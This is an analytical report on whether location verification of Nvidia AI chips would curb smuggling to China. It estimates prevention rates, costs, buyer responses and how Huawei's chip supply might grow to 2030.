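In late 2025 a server with eight B300s cost about $500,000 in the United States and sold for about $600,000 in China, so a 17 per cent chance of losing the sale would have wiped out a smuggler's expected profit. By early December 2026 the server cost $550,000 and sold for $3 million, and the chance needed had risen to 82 per cent. A lower chance would deter a smuggler who also fears prison or has to share the profit with middlemen. But the same verification system would deter far fewer smugglers at today's prices than at last year's.

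More Chinese chips could reverse this. If buyers could easily get Ascend chips, they would pay less for smuggled servers, so a smaller risk would be enough to deter smugglers. Verification would then stop a larger fraction of diversion, although there would be less diversion to stop.

### Which chips verification would miss

Verification cannot affect chips already in China. Smugglers will have brought in about 1.16 million H100e by the end of 2026, according to the central estimates. If Congress passes the Act this month and Commerce takes the full year that the June text allows, another 500,000 H100e could arrive before the checks begin.

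These older chips will matter less as new ones arrive. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and in a more recent analysis it put the latest annual increase at 2.6-fold. If capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the chips in use today would provide 38 per cent of the world's capacity after one year and 6 per cent after three.

China's stock is growing more slowly. ChinaTalk's inventory and the estimates for 2026 imply that it grew 1.9-fold during the year, from about 1.8 million to 3.5 million H100e. If it keeps growing at that rate, today's stock will provide 53 per cent of the computing power inside China in one year and 15 per cent in three. Verification would therefore take several years to affect most of the chips China uses, even if it stopped every new shipment.

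The old chips may lose importance even faster for running AI agents. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than its rated 8-bit computing power. A stock of older chips would therefore provide a smaller share of the world's agent capacity than of its computing power measured in H100e.

Verification would also miss some chips outside China:

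- **Older models.** Nvidia's identity check does not work on the Hopper generation. Nvidia was considering support for Hopper and the still older Ampere generation in December 2025, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025). This gap should shrink as smugglers turn to Blackwell chips.
- **Chips in transit or storage.** IAPS warns that pings reveal little until the buyer installs the chips. A deadline for connecting them would limit how long a chip could stay silent without explanation.
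- **Chips kept offline.** Some honest owners also keep their chips off the internet for security, so the verifier would need to inspect those sites.
- **Chips in the United States.** The June text exempts them, although they may already be the smugglers' largest source.

The exemption for American data centres is probably the most serious of these gaps, because smugglers could buy more there as checks elsewhere became stricter.

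### An estimate of the prevention rate

The prevention rate can be broken down into five quantities:

prevention rate = coverage × [deterred + (1 − deterred) × flagged × acted on × still to come]

"Coverage" is the fraction of diverted computing power that is in chips subject to verification, after smugglers have adjusted to it. "Deterred" is the fraction of this covered trade that smugglers give up in advance. "Flagged" is the chance that the system detects the remaining covered trade, and "acted on" is the chance that somebody then cuts off the supplier. "Still to come" is the fraction of the supplier's trade that the cutoff prevents, which was two-thirds in the monthly shipments example.

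The inputs in the table are rough judgements, not published estimates.

| System | Coverage | Deterred | Flagged | Acted on | Still to come | Prevention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's rule for neoclouds only | 20% | 20% | 70% | 30% | 50% | 6% |
| Central pings under the June text | 50% | 30% | 80% | 40% | 50% | 21% |
| The same with enough investigators | 50% | 50% | 90% | 80% | 60% | 36% |
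| The same with chips in the United States covered | 80% | 50% | 90% | 80% | 60% | 57% |

If the ping system in the second row flagged every covered chip that smugglers diverted, and deterrence stayed the same, the prevention rate would rise only from 21 to 22 per cent. More investigators or wider coverage would raise it much more.

Deterrence is the weakest part of the estimate. It accounts for almost three-quarters of the 21 per cent, and Feldgoise thinks its size can't be known. If verification deterred nobody, the system in the second row would stop only 8 per cent of diversion.

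The 40 per cent assumed earlier is therefore optimistic for the June text, even with generous funding for BIS. At 21 per cent, with buyers replacing a fifth of the computing power they lose, verification would deny China about 84,000 H100e a year.

### Why the cost estimates differ

In its 2024 paper on location verification, IAPS estimates that a software scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, which is by far the lowest public figure. CSET describes the cost as feasible but non-trivial. The two assessments most likely differ because IAPS priced only the software and servers, while CSET's preferred system also needs a central register, an operator and inspectors.

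The software could well be cheap. Nvidia's chips already have the hardware to communicate, so Nvidia would only need to issue a firmware update, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). James Petrie, a former firmware engineer at Intel, told the magazine that the update would not be much work. The verifier could rent its landmark servers from cloud companies and would need fewer than 500 for good accuracy worldwide.

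Confirming only that chips are outside China would take even fewer servers. If renting a server costs $500 a month, 20 servers would cost $600,000 over five years, which fits IAPS's estimate. A network of 500 servers would cost $3 million a year.

The table adds the other parts of CSET's preferred system. All the prices and quantities are assumptions except the number of servers (500), which comes from the upper limit AI Frontiers reports.

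| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark servers | 500 at $500 a month | $3 million |
| Central register and operator | 50 staff at $200,000 | $10 million |
| Inspections | 400 at $25,000 | $10 million |
| Investigations | 100 investigators at $250,000 | $25 million |
| Work for chip owners | 2 million chips at $10 | $20 million |
| Total | | $68 million |

On these assumptions, more than half the money goes on inspecting sites and investigating suspects, and less than 5 per cent on the servers. The total is about 15 per cent of the budget the White House requested for BIS for 2027, though chip owners would pay some of the cost. The total excludes any sales Nvidia might lose because buyers dislike tracking.

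Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking chips is not feasible at scale, because it would take vast infrastructure, reliable international cooperation and intensive verification. The infrastructure objection is weak if 500 rented servers are enough. The need for cooperation is a bigger problem, because American inspectors may need a foreign government's help to visit a site or obtain a reseller's records.

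### The cost of each H100e denied

If verification cost $68 million a year and denied China 84,000 H100e, it would cost about $810 per H100e denied. At Nvidia's price, a B300 costs about $17,000 per H100e, and one bought from a smuggler in December cost over $160,000. Even if the true cost of verification were ten times higher, denying an H100e would cost less than half as much as buying one at Nvidia's price.

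Additional spending may be more cost-effective than the average. Another 100 investigators would cost $25 million. If they were enough to raise the prevention rate from 21 to 36 per cent, they would deny China a further 60,000 H100e, at about $420 each. BIS might well need more than 100, because it would also have to train them and get help from other governments.

The costs in the table don't depend on how powerful a chip is, so the cost per H100e falls as chips improve, unless buyers find the chips easier to replace. The next table keeps the number of diverted chips at 217,000 a year, the number of B300s that would make up the estimate for 2026.

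| H100e per diverted chip | Replacement rate | Cost per H100e denied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (H100) | 20% | $1,870 |
| 2.3 (B300) | 20% | $810 |
| 5 (a future chip) | 20% | $370 |
| 5 | 60% | $750 |
| 5 | 90% | $3,000 |

With the future chip, denying an H100e would cost more than it does today only if the replacement rate rose from 20 per cent to more than 63 per cent. Spare Chinese capacity or open H200 sales could cause such a rise. Without either, better Nvidia chips should make verification cheaper per H100e denied.

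The cost also depends on how many chips are exported and smuggled. If both numbers doubled, chip owners would have twice as much work, but the number of servers would not change. Assuming the same staff could cope, the total cost would rise to $88 million and the cost per H100e denied would fall to about $520. If exports doubled but smuggling did not change, the cost per H100e denied would rise to about $1,050, because the system would check more legally held chips for each smuggled one it stopped.

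### The value of knowing where chips are

Location records would be useful even if China could replace every blocked chip. The most obvious use is to measure smuggling, because existing estimates depend heavily on a guess at how much remains undiscovered.

A register would let BIS count the chips that fail to report their location, by seller, country and delivery date. The count would include some chips that weren't smuggled and miss those that verification doesn't cover, but inspectors could correct for the false alarms by checking a random sample. If the count showed that smuggling was much smaller than people thought, Congress could spend the money elsewhere.

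The records could also help prosecutors. A signed reply connects a particular chip with an area and a time, and the register would show who was responsible for the chip when the replies stopped. This would not prove that the chip went to China or show who sent it there. IAPS has proposed rewards for whistleblowers alongside software verification, and an insider could name the people who diverted the chip.

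Verification might also let the United States restrict fewer countries. BIS extended its controls from China and a few other countries in 2022 to all but 18 countries in 2025, partly because of smuggling, according to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. BIS has since paused much of that expansion, but in November it introduced new licence requirements for Malaysia and four other countries. If exporters could show that their chips stayed in Malaysia, BIS would have less reason to delay honest sales there. This benefit would disappear if Chinese chips became so plentiful that Washington gave up controlling exports to China, because honest buyers in Malaysia would then need no licence anyway.

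Companies also have commercial reasons to track chips, and these do not depend on what Huawei produces. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* mentions growing concern about counterfeits and describes how employees used to watch a production run and then follow every sealed crate. IAPS says location checks could also help find stolen chips that are in use.

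IAPS also sees export controls as a chance to test methods for a future international AI agreement, under which countries would need to check each other's computing power. Such an agreement would have to cover Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's. Experience with tracking Western chips could therefore become more valuable as Chinese production grows, if Beijing agreed to have its own chips checked.

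## Whether tracking Western chips drives buyers to Chinese ones

The estimate of $68 million a year for verification leaves out any sales that American chipmakers would lose because buyers dislike tracking, as opponents usually call it. If those buyers went to Huawei, verification would help to build up the Chinese supply that could make it pointless. Transformer describes this as the risk of a self-defeating prophecy. The argument has four steps:

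1. A tracking requirement makes buyers distrust American chips.
2. Some of these buyers choose Chinese chips instead.
3. Their money pays for Huawei's research and software.
4. Chinese chips become better and more plentiful, so each blocked Nvidia chip is easier to replace.

Chinese officials have objected to tracking, but there seems to be no public evidence of a buyer choosing a Chinese chip because of it. And as long as Huawei is short of memory, it can't make many more chips to fill extra orders.

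### Why buyers might distrust tracked chips

American industry groups have made the first two steps of the argument. SIA (2026), the chipmakers' association, opposed the Chip Security Act in March, saying that rushing unproven features into law "risks undermining global trust in American semiconductor technologies". The Information Technology Industry Council goes further in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, arguing that a mandate would look like American government control over AI and push countries that should be core customers towards other suppliers. The council accepts that companies can have good commercial reasons to verify location, so it objects more to the government's role than to the technology. TechNet, another industry group, adds that remote checks could conflict with other countries' laws on data storage and access.

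These groups represent companies that would have to comply with the Act, so their forecasts are weak evidence. Some supporters have a commercial interest too, because they could gain business from the Act. Six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology told congressional leaders in June that it would make American chipmakers more competitive, according to ProPakistani's *US to Location Track AI Chips to Prevent China Exports* (2026).

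Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, argued that a built-in kill switch would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. It cited the Clipper chip of 1993, an encryption device with a backdoor for the American government. CSIS adds that European and Asian companies marketed alternatives to the chip by appealing to privacy and sovereignty. This is the best precedent for the first two steps, but the Clipper chip exposed the content of private messages, while a ping reveals only a chip's identity and roughly how far away it is.

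Nvidia's statement accepted optional software that the user controls. *The Chip Security Act: Separating Fact From Fiction*, by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, uses this concession against the company and points out that ping-based verification can run as software on the owner's machines without affecting the chip's work. It also says that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes only says that the Act does not require them.

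A cautious buyer might still see location checks as the first step towards remote control, and so find the current wording less than reassuring. Days after Beijing questioned Nvidia about tracking, a senior American official confirmed that Washington was discussing "software or physical changes" to chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). Newsroom America reports that Representative Bill Foster plans a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate advanced chips.

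### What Beijing objected to in the H20

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to explain "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20, only weeks after Washington had allowed sales of the chip to resume. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's statement, which cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and American experts' statements that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was already mature. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) also mentioned the lawmakers' proposals.

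Neither reason shows that the H20 contained a tracker, and Nvidia denied that it had any backdoor. The company published its statement about kill switches in English and Chinese the following week, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. The regulator was reacting to a bill that Congress had not passed, so some of the distrust already exists, and abandoning the Act now might not remove it.

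The summons itself carried little legal risk. Geopolitechs puts the likely maximum fine for a company at 500,000 yuan, about $75,000. The greater danger was a formal security review like the one the American memory maker Micron failed in May 2023. Operators of critical infrastructure, mainly government agencies and state-owned companies, then had to stop buying from Micron, and many private companies became wary too.

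The Micron case also shows that Beijing did not need tracking as a reason to turn against American chips.

| Date | What happened in China | Was Congress considering chip tracking? |
|---|---|---|
| March–May 2023 | The regulator reviewed Micron's products and failed them | No |
| December 2024 | Calls to buy fewer American chips as "no longer safe or reliable" | No |
| July 2025 | The regulator questioned Nvidia about the H20 | Yes |
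| Autumn 2025 | Regulators banned purchases of the H20 | Yes |
| By August 2026 | Regulators let in some H200s, case by case | Yes |

In December 2024, five months before Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, SIA itself said that Beijing was trying to build an "independent and controllable" chip industry by influencing both supply and demand. That policy therefore predates the bill, though tracking gave Beijing another argument for it.

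### Purchases that might have turned on tracking

The ban on buying H20s comes closest to being a purchase decision based on tracking. It came soon after the regulator's questions, but Beijing had other reasons to discourage the chip. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese scepticism rose sharply after two US cabinet members, Scott Bessent and Howard Lutnick, publicly called the H20 outdated and said that selling it could hold back Huawei. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* describes the Chinese government as wary of American control over its supply of advanced chips. Washington had cut off the H20 that April, so Beijing had good reason to worry about supply regardless of tracking.

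The H200 approvals are modest evidence against the objection that tracking drives buyers to Chinese chips. Beijing let in some H200s after a House committee had unanimously approved the Act, so the prospect of tracking did not stop it from allowing them. But Nvidia's identity check does not work on the H200, and the approvals don't show how Beijing would treat a chip that answers location pings.

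The location check works on the B300. *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that these banned chips were found in the network of a state-owned company, the kind of organisation that a security warning should influence most. The chips could have belonged to one of China Telecom's customers. Still, smuggled B300s became about five times as expensive in 2026, long after the regulator publicly raised its concerns, so buyers evidently did not fear hidden trackers enough to stay away. But they can choose not to install Nvidia's optional software, so their behaviour is weaker evidence of how they would respond to a mandatory system.

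Outside China, some customers have accepted location checks voluntarily. Nvidia said on 30 November that its Fleet Intelligence tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That is less than 2 per cent of the number Nvidia is expected to make in 2026, and customers may have installed the tool to monitor temperature and faults.

Nvidia now requires its monitoring tool for neoclouds outside the United States, which will soon provide a better test of whether tracking drives buyers to Chinese chips. In Southeast Asia, cloud providers must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. If some of them switched to Huawei in 2027, that could be the first solid evidence that it does.

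The remote-access rule would complicate the test because it affects many of the same companies. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, notes that the changes matter particularly to Nvidia's partners in Malaysia and Singapore. A provider that loses its Chinese customers may leave Nvidia for that reason alone. If a provider that had never served Chinese customers switched to Huawei, that would be stronger evidence that tracking drives buyers away.

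### What extra demand does while memory is scarce

Suppose tracking leads a Chinese company to turn down a licensed H200 and order Ascends instead. Huawei cannot make many more chips without more high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so the company would mostly get Ascends that another Chinese buyer would have had. China would have one fewer H200 and hardly any more Ascends, so in the short run, distrust of legal imports would reduce its computing power.

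Distrust of tracked chips among buyers in other countries would have a similar effect. If a data centre in Malaysia chose Ascends, Huawei would have to export chips it could have sold in China. CSIS expects much of the benefit from this distrust to go to chipmakers in Europe and Israel, whose sales would not pay for Huawei's research.

The memory shortage limits Huawei's income less than it limits its output, because Huawei can charge more for the same chips. If the system in the June text stopped 21 per cent of the diversion estimated for 2026, it would block about 105,000 H100e a year, or about 6 per cent of China's new supply, excluding rented chips. If buyers cut their purchases by 1 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in price, and output could not grow, prices would rise by about 6 per cent. Huawei would earn roughly 6 per cent more from its chips if it raised its prices by the same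 amount.

So verification could help pay for Huawei's research even during the shortage, because blocking smuggled chips would raise prices and increase Huawei's income. This effect would not depend on how buyers feel about tracking. A customs raid in Kuala Lumpur that stopped the same number of servers would raise prices just as much.

Huawei's software could also improve without any increase in chip production. If a leading AI developer lost its smuggled Nvidia chips and outbid a less skilled company for Huawei's Ascend chips, its engineers would write new code for them and find faults in Huawei's CANN software. Some of that work would help later users. This may be the most important way verification strengthens Huawei at present, though nobody seems to have measured it.

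### How much of the effect belongs to verification

Much of the evidence that American policy helps Chinese chipmakers is about export controls as a whole. CSIS says that Beijing used earlier controls to justify large investments in the chip designers Biren and Moore Threads, and predicts that it will use tracking the same way. Huang's claim that shutting out Nvidia accelerated China's chip industry is also about restrictions on legal sales.

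Verification would add little to the demand that American and Chinese restrictions already send towards Huawei. By January 2026, Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s, and the restrictions kept nearly all of them out. The 105,000 H100e that verification might block in a year is about 5 per cent of that unmet demand. Buyers may have ordered more than they needed because they expected a shortage, but even if real demand was half as large, the share would be about 10 per cent.

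Beijing also gives Huawei plenty of reason to expand whether or not American chips are tracked. If the draft plan for a $295 billion network of data centres goes ahead with 80 per cent Chinese chips, Huawei and its memory suppliers can count on years of orders. Any extra demand from buyers who refuse tracked American chips would hardly change their investment plans.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that restrictions on whole regions give other countries a reason to invest in Chinese technology, and that location verification could reduce demand for Chinese chips by replacing those restrictions. This depends on the US relaxing its controls in return, but in November it tightened them.

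### When memory is no longer scarce

The memory shortage is a good answer to the objection only while it lasts. If CXMT, China's largest memory maker, learned to make HBM in large quantities, or if Washington relaxed its controls on HBM, Huawei could make more chips to meet new orders. It may already be able to do so to some extent with the Ascend 950PR, which uses slower memory. More demand for chips that process prompts could lead Huawei to make more 950PRs even while China is short of HBM.

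If memory were plentiful, distrust of legal imports would no longer reduce China's computing power. Suppose Washington and Beijing allowed sales of a million H200s a year, and tracking led buyers to choose Huawei chips in place of a tenth of them. Huawei would have to make about 200,000 more Ascend 950DTs to match the rated speed of the 100,000 rejected H200s. China's total computing power would stay the same that year, but Huawei would take in about $4 billion more, at the $20,000 per chip that Epoch AI assumes, and could spend some of it on better chips and more capacity.

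Distrust of tracked chips would cancel the benefit of verification only if it added as much to China's computing power as verification removes, an estimated 84,000 H100e a year. Chinese chip output would have to rise by about 8 per cent of its 2026 level, on top of any increase that replaced the rejected imports. For training, the rise would have to be about 15 per cent, because Ascend chips train models at only about half their rated speed.

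The percentage needed falls as Chinese output grows. If output doubled and verification still denied China 84,000 H100e a year, an increase of about 4 per cent would be enough, or 8 per cent for training. The objection is therefore weak in December 2026, but it could become serious once Huawei has spare chips to sell, particularly if Washington has reopened legal sales by then and there are more Chinese customers to lose.

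Washington could reduce the risk of driving buyers to Chinese chips by letting those who distrust American software accept on-site audits instead of location pings, as the Act allows. In CSET's simulations, however, inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings did.

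## How the value changes under different growth paths to 2030

Verification is worth less when the diverted chips it could stop are few compared with what China makes for itself. Suppose smugglers divert a fraction d of Nvidia's output, N, and Huawei's output is a fraction h of Nvidia's. Then

diverted compute ÷ Huawei's output = (d × N) ÷ (h × N) = d ÷ h

Forecasters usually give Huawei's output as a percentage of Nvidia's, so that ratio is convenient to use even though Nvidia's output cancels out of the calculation. Huawei's output is now about 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI's projections for 2028 range from about 1 per cent, if Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), to 11 per cent, if it smuggles in enormous amounts of foreign HBM.

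| Share of Nvidia's output diverted (d) | h = 1% | h = 4% | h = 11% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 25% | 9% |
| 2.2% (estimate for 2026) | 220% | 55% | 20% |
| 5.5% (estimate for 2025) | 550% | 138% | 50% |

### How much of Nvidia's output smugglers divert

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 280,000 chips into China in 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 110,000 to 751,000. Nvidia sold about 4.5 million chips that year, so d was about 6 per cent by number of chips, with a range of 2 to 17 per cent.

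Measuring d by computing power gives a similar result. *The 1 Number That Shows Why Nvidia Is Not Done Growing* (Duprey, 2026) reports that Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. If its shipments grew during the year at the industry's rate of 2.5-fold a year, it shipped about 8.7 million in 2025. The 480,000 H100e smuggled that year would be 5.5 per cent of that total, with a range of 2 to 15 per cent. Even if Nvidia had shipped as much in every quarter as in the last, d would still be 4 per cent.

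Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the smuggling estimate. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI is more confident in its figures for Nvidia than for any other designer.

The share of Nvidia's output smuggled to China (d) fell to about 2.2 per cent in 2026, or 500,000 H100e out of 23 million, because Nvidia's output grew about 2.6-fold while smuggling did not shrink. Huawei's output was 3.8 per cent of Nvidia's (h), so the smuggled chips were equivalent to 57 per cent of Huawei's output (d ÷ h). If verification prevented 21 per cent of smuggling and China replaced 20 per cent of what it lost, verification would deny China the equivalent of about a tenth of Huawei's output.

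### Why Huawei's share could fall by 2028

Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will produce nearly 100 million H100e in 2028. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce just under one million, only slightly more than its total for 2026. The comparison is unfavorable to Huawei because the projection leaves out chips with foreign HBM or slower Chinese memory, which account for most of its computing power in 2026.

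The gap has two parts, which multiply:

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei, with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | nearly 200 times | about 100 times |

Epoch AI expects the memory maker CXMT to increase its HBM production from 30,000 wafer starts a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028, with better yields, which would narrow the memory gap. Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75 to 65 per cent as other Chinese designers compete for it. Meanwhile, Nvidia moves to chips that do far more arithmetic per gigabyte of memory.

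That second change depends partly on how much memory Nvidia puts in Rubin Ultra, its main chip of 2028, and Nvidia may not have decided this yet. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes, although early reports said a terabyte. With four times the memory per chip, the same HBM supply would be enough for only a quarter as many chips, and Nvidia's lead would shrink accordingly.

Smuggled memory could lift Huawei's output well above 1 per cent of Nvidia's. If Huawei obtained ten times as much foreign HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese factories, it would produce about 11 million H100e, or 11 per cent of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI considers this implausible because the memory would cost over $40 billion.

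Huawei comes closer to Nvidia in memory speed, which matters more for generating text. On this measure, its output with Chinese HBM rises from 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 per cent in 2028.

If smugglers keep bringing in about 217,000 chips a year, and a typical chip equals 5 H100e by 2028, they would divert 1.1 million H100e that year. That is about 1 per cent of Nvidia's projected output and slightly more than Huawei could make with Chinese HBM.

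### Huawei's faster roadmap

Epoch AI's report puts the performance gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's best chips at about 17.5 times in 2027. Nvidia's Rubin performs 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, and Huawei's Ascend 950 performs 2,000 trillion. McGuire calculated a gap of 17 times from the 2025 roadmaps.

Huawei has since moved up the launch of its next chip. The Ascend 960DT is due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Peddie notes that this puts the 960DT, the training version, three quarters ahead of the old schedule. If the 960DT is twice as fast as the 950, as Huawei originally planned, the gap with Rubin will fall to about nine times when the 960DT ships. The 960PR may be a sign that Huawei will keep making some chips with slower memory, which would raise its output above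 Epoch AI's projection.

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) reports that Huawei's new roadmap aims for a sevenfold improvement over two generations, while the old one implied fourfold. If the sevenfold figure refers to 4-bit arithmetic, the Ascend 970 would slightly outperform a B300, the Nvidia chip that smugglers sell today. But the 970 was due only in late 2028, and by then smugglers may have Nvidia's Rubin chips, each of which would match two and a half 970s.

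Little of the improvement can come from smaller transistors, because the process that SMIC, Huawei's foundry, will probably use for the 970 fits only about 20 per cent more of them into the same area. Huawei therefore has to rely on larger packages with more silicon, and on circuits designed for low-precision arithmetic. Larger packages fail more often, and each failure wastes more good parts. Somala and Bye still expect Huawei to be around four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

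A roadmap also doesn't show how many chips Huawei can make. In September, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei had postponed selling its AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home.

### LogicFolding

Huawei plans to get around its poor access to lithography machines with LogicFolding, which stacks one layer of logic on top of another. This can fit twice as many transistors into the same area without making them smaller. Signals can also take a short vertical path between layers instead of a longer one across the chip, which saves time and power. The layers need very many connections, so manufacturers join tiny copper pads directly, a technique known as hybrid bonding.

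Huawei is using its folded chip design in phones first. Its 2026 phone chip has 238 million transistors per square millimetre, 54 per cent more than the previous model. The company expects to reach 292 million by 2030 and 400 million in 2031.

An AI chip is much harder to fold. Both dies in a stack have to work, so without testing them first

yield of a two-layer stack = (yield of one die)²

About half of the stacks would work at the 70 per cent yield assumed earlier for a small phone die, but little more than 1 per cent would at the 12 per cent yield of an 800-square-millimetre die. Testing dies before bonding them avoids much of this waste. Export controls don't cover the machines that place tested dies, so Chinese companies can still buy them. Heat is another problem, because an AI chip uses hundreds of watts, while a phone chip uses perhaps 10.

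LogicFolding will have almost no effect on China's chip supply before 2030, because Epoch AI expects the first folded Ascend, the 990, that year. It could matter a lot afterwards by letting Huawei put more computing power beside each gigabyte of memory, the area where Epoch AI expects Huawei's disadvantage to grow most. However, Nvidia reportedly plans to stack logic in 2028, using transistors about twice as dense.

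### Three paths

The paths below are scenarios for 2030, based partly on the author's own judgements. Each converts Huawei's output into a national total by assuming that Huawei gets about two-thirds of China's HBM, as in Epoch AI's model for 2028.

**Slow growth.** Huawei depends on Chinese HBM and produces about one million H100e in 2028, bringing China's total to 1.5 million. That total doubles to 3 million by 2030. The November rule on remote access makes this path a little more likely because, according to Morrison Foerster, it also gives foreign foundries fewer ways to clear advanced chips for designers that the US government has not approved.

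**If the roadmap is met**, CXMT increases its HBM capacity tenfold between the end of 2026 and 2030, which Epoch AI considers reasonable, and Huawei keeps doubling the speed of its chips. Scaling down Epoch AI's more optimistic calculation for 2030 gives about 8 million H100e for Huawei and 12 million for China as a whole.

In the **memory breakthrough** path, China's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) capacity grows 18-fold. Epoch AI's rough calculation puts Huawei at 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030. The midpoint implies about 22 million for China as a whole, and factories have spare chips.

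There is some evidence for a breakthrough. Huawei plans to present an HBM design with twice the data-pin density of the chips Samsung and SK Hynix now mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). Futurum's *Escape Velocity* expects China to stop depending on foreign suppliers for the newest generation of HBM by 2028 and for AI processors by 2027 or 2028. It notes that Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips grew almost 14-fold between late 2023 and late 2025. But Huawei made many of those chips with Taiwanese dies and Korean memory, so the revenue growth is better evidence of strong demand than of independence from foreign suppliers.

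On the first two paths, smugglers still bring in 217,000 chips a year. By 2030 most of these are Rubins, which count as about 9 H100e each, so diversion reaches 2 million H100e. After a breakthrough, that trade halves because buyers have a good alternative. Smugglers also earn less, so verification deters a larger share of them and the prevention rate rises from 21 to 29 per cent. The table assumes no legal imports on all three paths and leaves out rented chips.

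| | Domestic supply (H100e) | Diversion (H100e) | Prevention rate | Replacement rate | Denied compute (H100e) | Share of new supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, for comparison | 1.1 million | 0.5 million | 21% | 20% | 84,000 | 5.1% |
| Slow growth, 2030 | 3 million | 2 million | 21% | 20% | 340,000 | 6.7% |
| Roadmap met, 2030 | 12 million | 2 million | 21% | 40% | 250,000 | 1.8% |
| Memory breakthrough, 2030 | 22 million | 1 million | 29% | 80% | 58,000 | 0.25% |

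If Huawei meets its roadmap, verification denies China three times as much computing power in 2030 as it would have in 2026, but that amount is only about a third as large a share of China's total. Both sides of the debate could cite this outcome. For comparison, 250,000 H100e is three times the current capacity of Huawei's Horinger data centre. It is also about a fifth of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world, based on the ratio in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026).

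A lithography breakthrough would probably come too late to change the table, since Epoch AI does not expect China to make its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. If one came early and doubled the computing power of every Chinese chip, the share on the last path would halve. The amount would hardly change unless buyers also found replacements more easily.

### Which assumption matters most

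The next table uses the path where Huawei meets its roadmap as the baseline and changes one input at a time. The ranges for prevention and replacement show the values that different policies could produce.

| Input | Low and high values | Denied compute (H100e) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention rate | 6% to 57% | 72,000 to 680,000 | 0.5% to 4.9% |
| Replacement rate | 90% to 5% | 42,000 to 400,000 | 0.3% to 2.9% |
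| Diversion | 0.5 to 4 million | 63,000 to 500,000 | 0.5% to 3.2% |
| Domestic supply | 22 to 3 million | 250,000 throughout | 1.1% to 5.0% |

China's domestic supply has the least effect, even on the share. The prevention and replacement rates each change the result about ninefold. Washington has a good deal of control over the prevention rate, through the number of investigators it hires and whether it includes chips in the United States. Uncertainty about the replacement rate is more dangerous because that rate can rise without any decision in Washington.

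The highest value for diversion assumes that smugglers bring in about twice as many chips as now. The lowest assumes that total smuggled computing power doesn't grow after 2026, so the number of smuggled chips falls by three-quarters as each becomes more powerful. Pressure on Malaysia and its neighbours could cause this, in which case other enforcement would already be stopping much of the smuggling that verification is meant to stop.

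By smuggling memory, China could replace more of the denied compute well before its own factories catch up. Replacing the 84,000 H100e that verification would deny at 2026 volumes would take about 168,000 extra Ascend 950DTs. SMIC has ample capacity to make their logic dies, but China lacks the roughly 20 million gigabytes of HBM they would need, allowing for packages that fail. That memory would cost $300 million at the price Epoch AI uses.

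Epoch AI calls that price very conservative, so the actual cost might be several times larger, but it would still be small compared with the $11 billion of suspicious server trade that Nanos and colleagues found in 2026. Smugglers would also have to bring in about three times as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Epoch AI thinks they do now, and location pings can't detect memory. A crackdown on memory distributors would therefore protect much of the benefit of verification.

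### The declining-value argument at its strongest

In one growth path, Huawei has met its roadmap by 2030, its chips are good enough for most inference, and Washington and Beijing both allow large legal imports. The assumed volume of those imports is 4.5 million H200s in a single year, the figure in a scenario by McGuire, who opposes exporting them.

Most of the smugglers' customers would then have no reason to pay extra. Those who wanted to serve users would buy Ascends, and many of the others would buy Nvidia chips legally. If three-quarters of the trade disappeared, diversion would fall to 500,000 H100e. With a prevention rate of 29 per cent and a replacement rate of 90 per cent, verification would deny China about 14,500 H100e a year, less than 0.1 per cent of its new supply.

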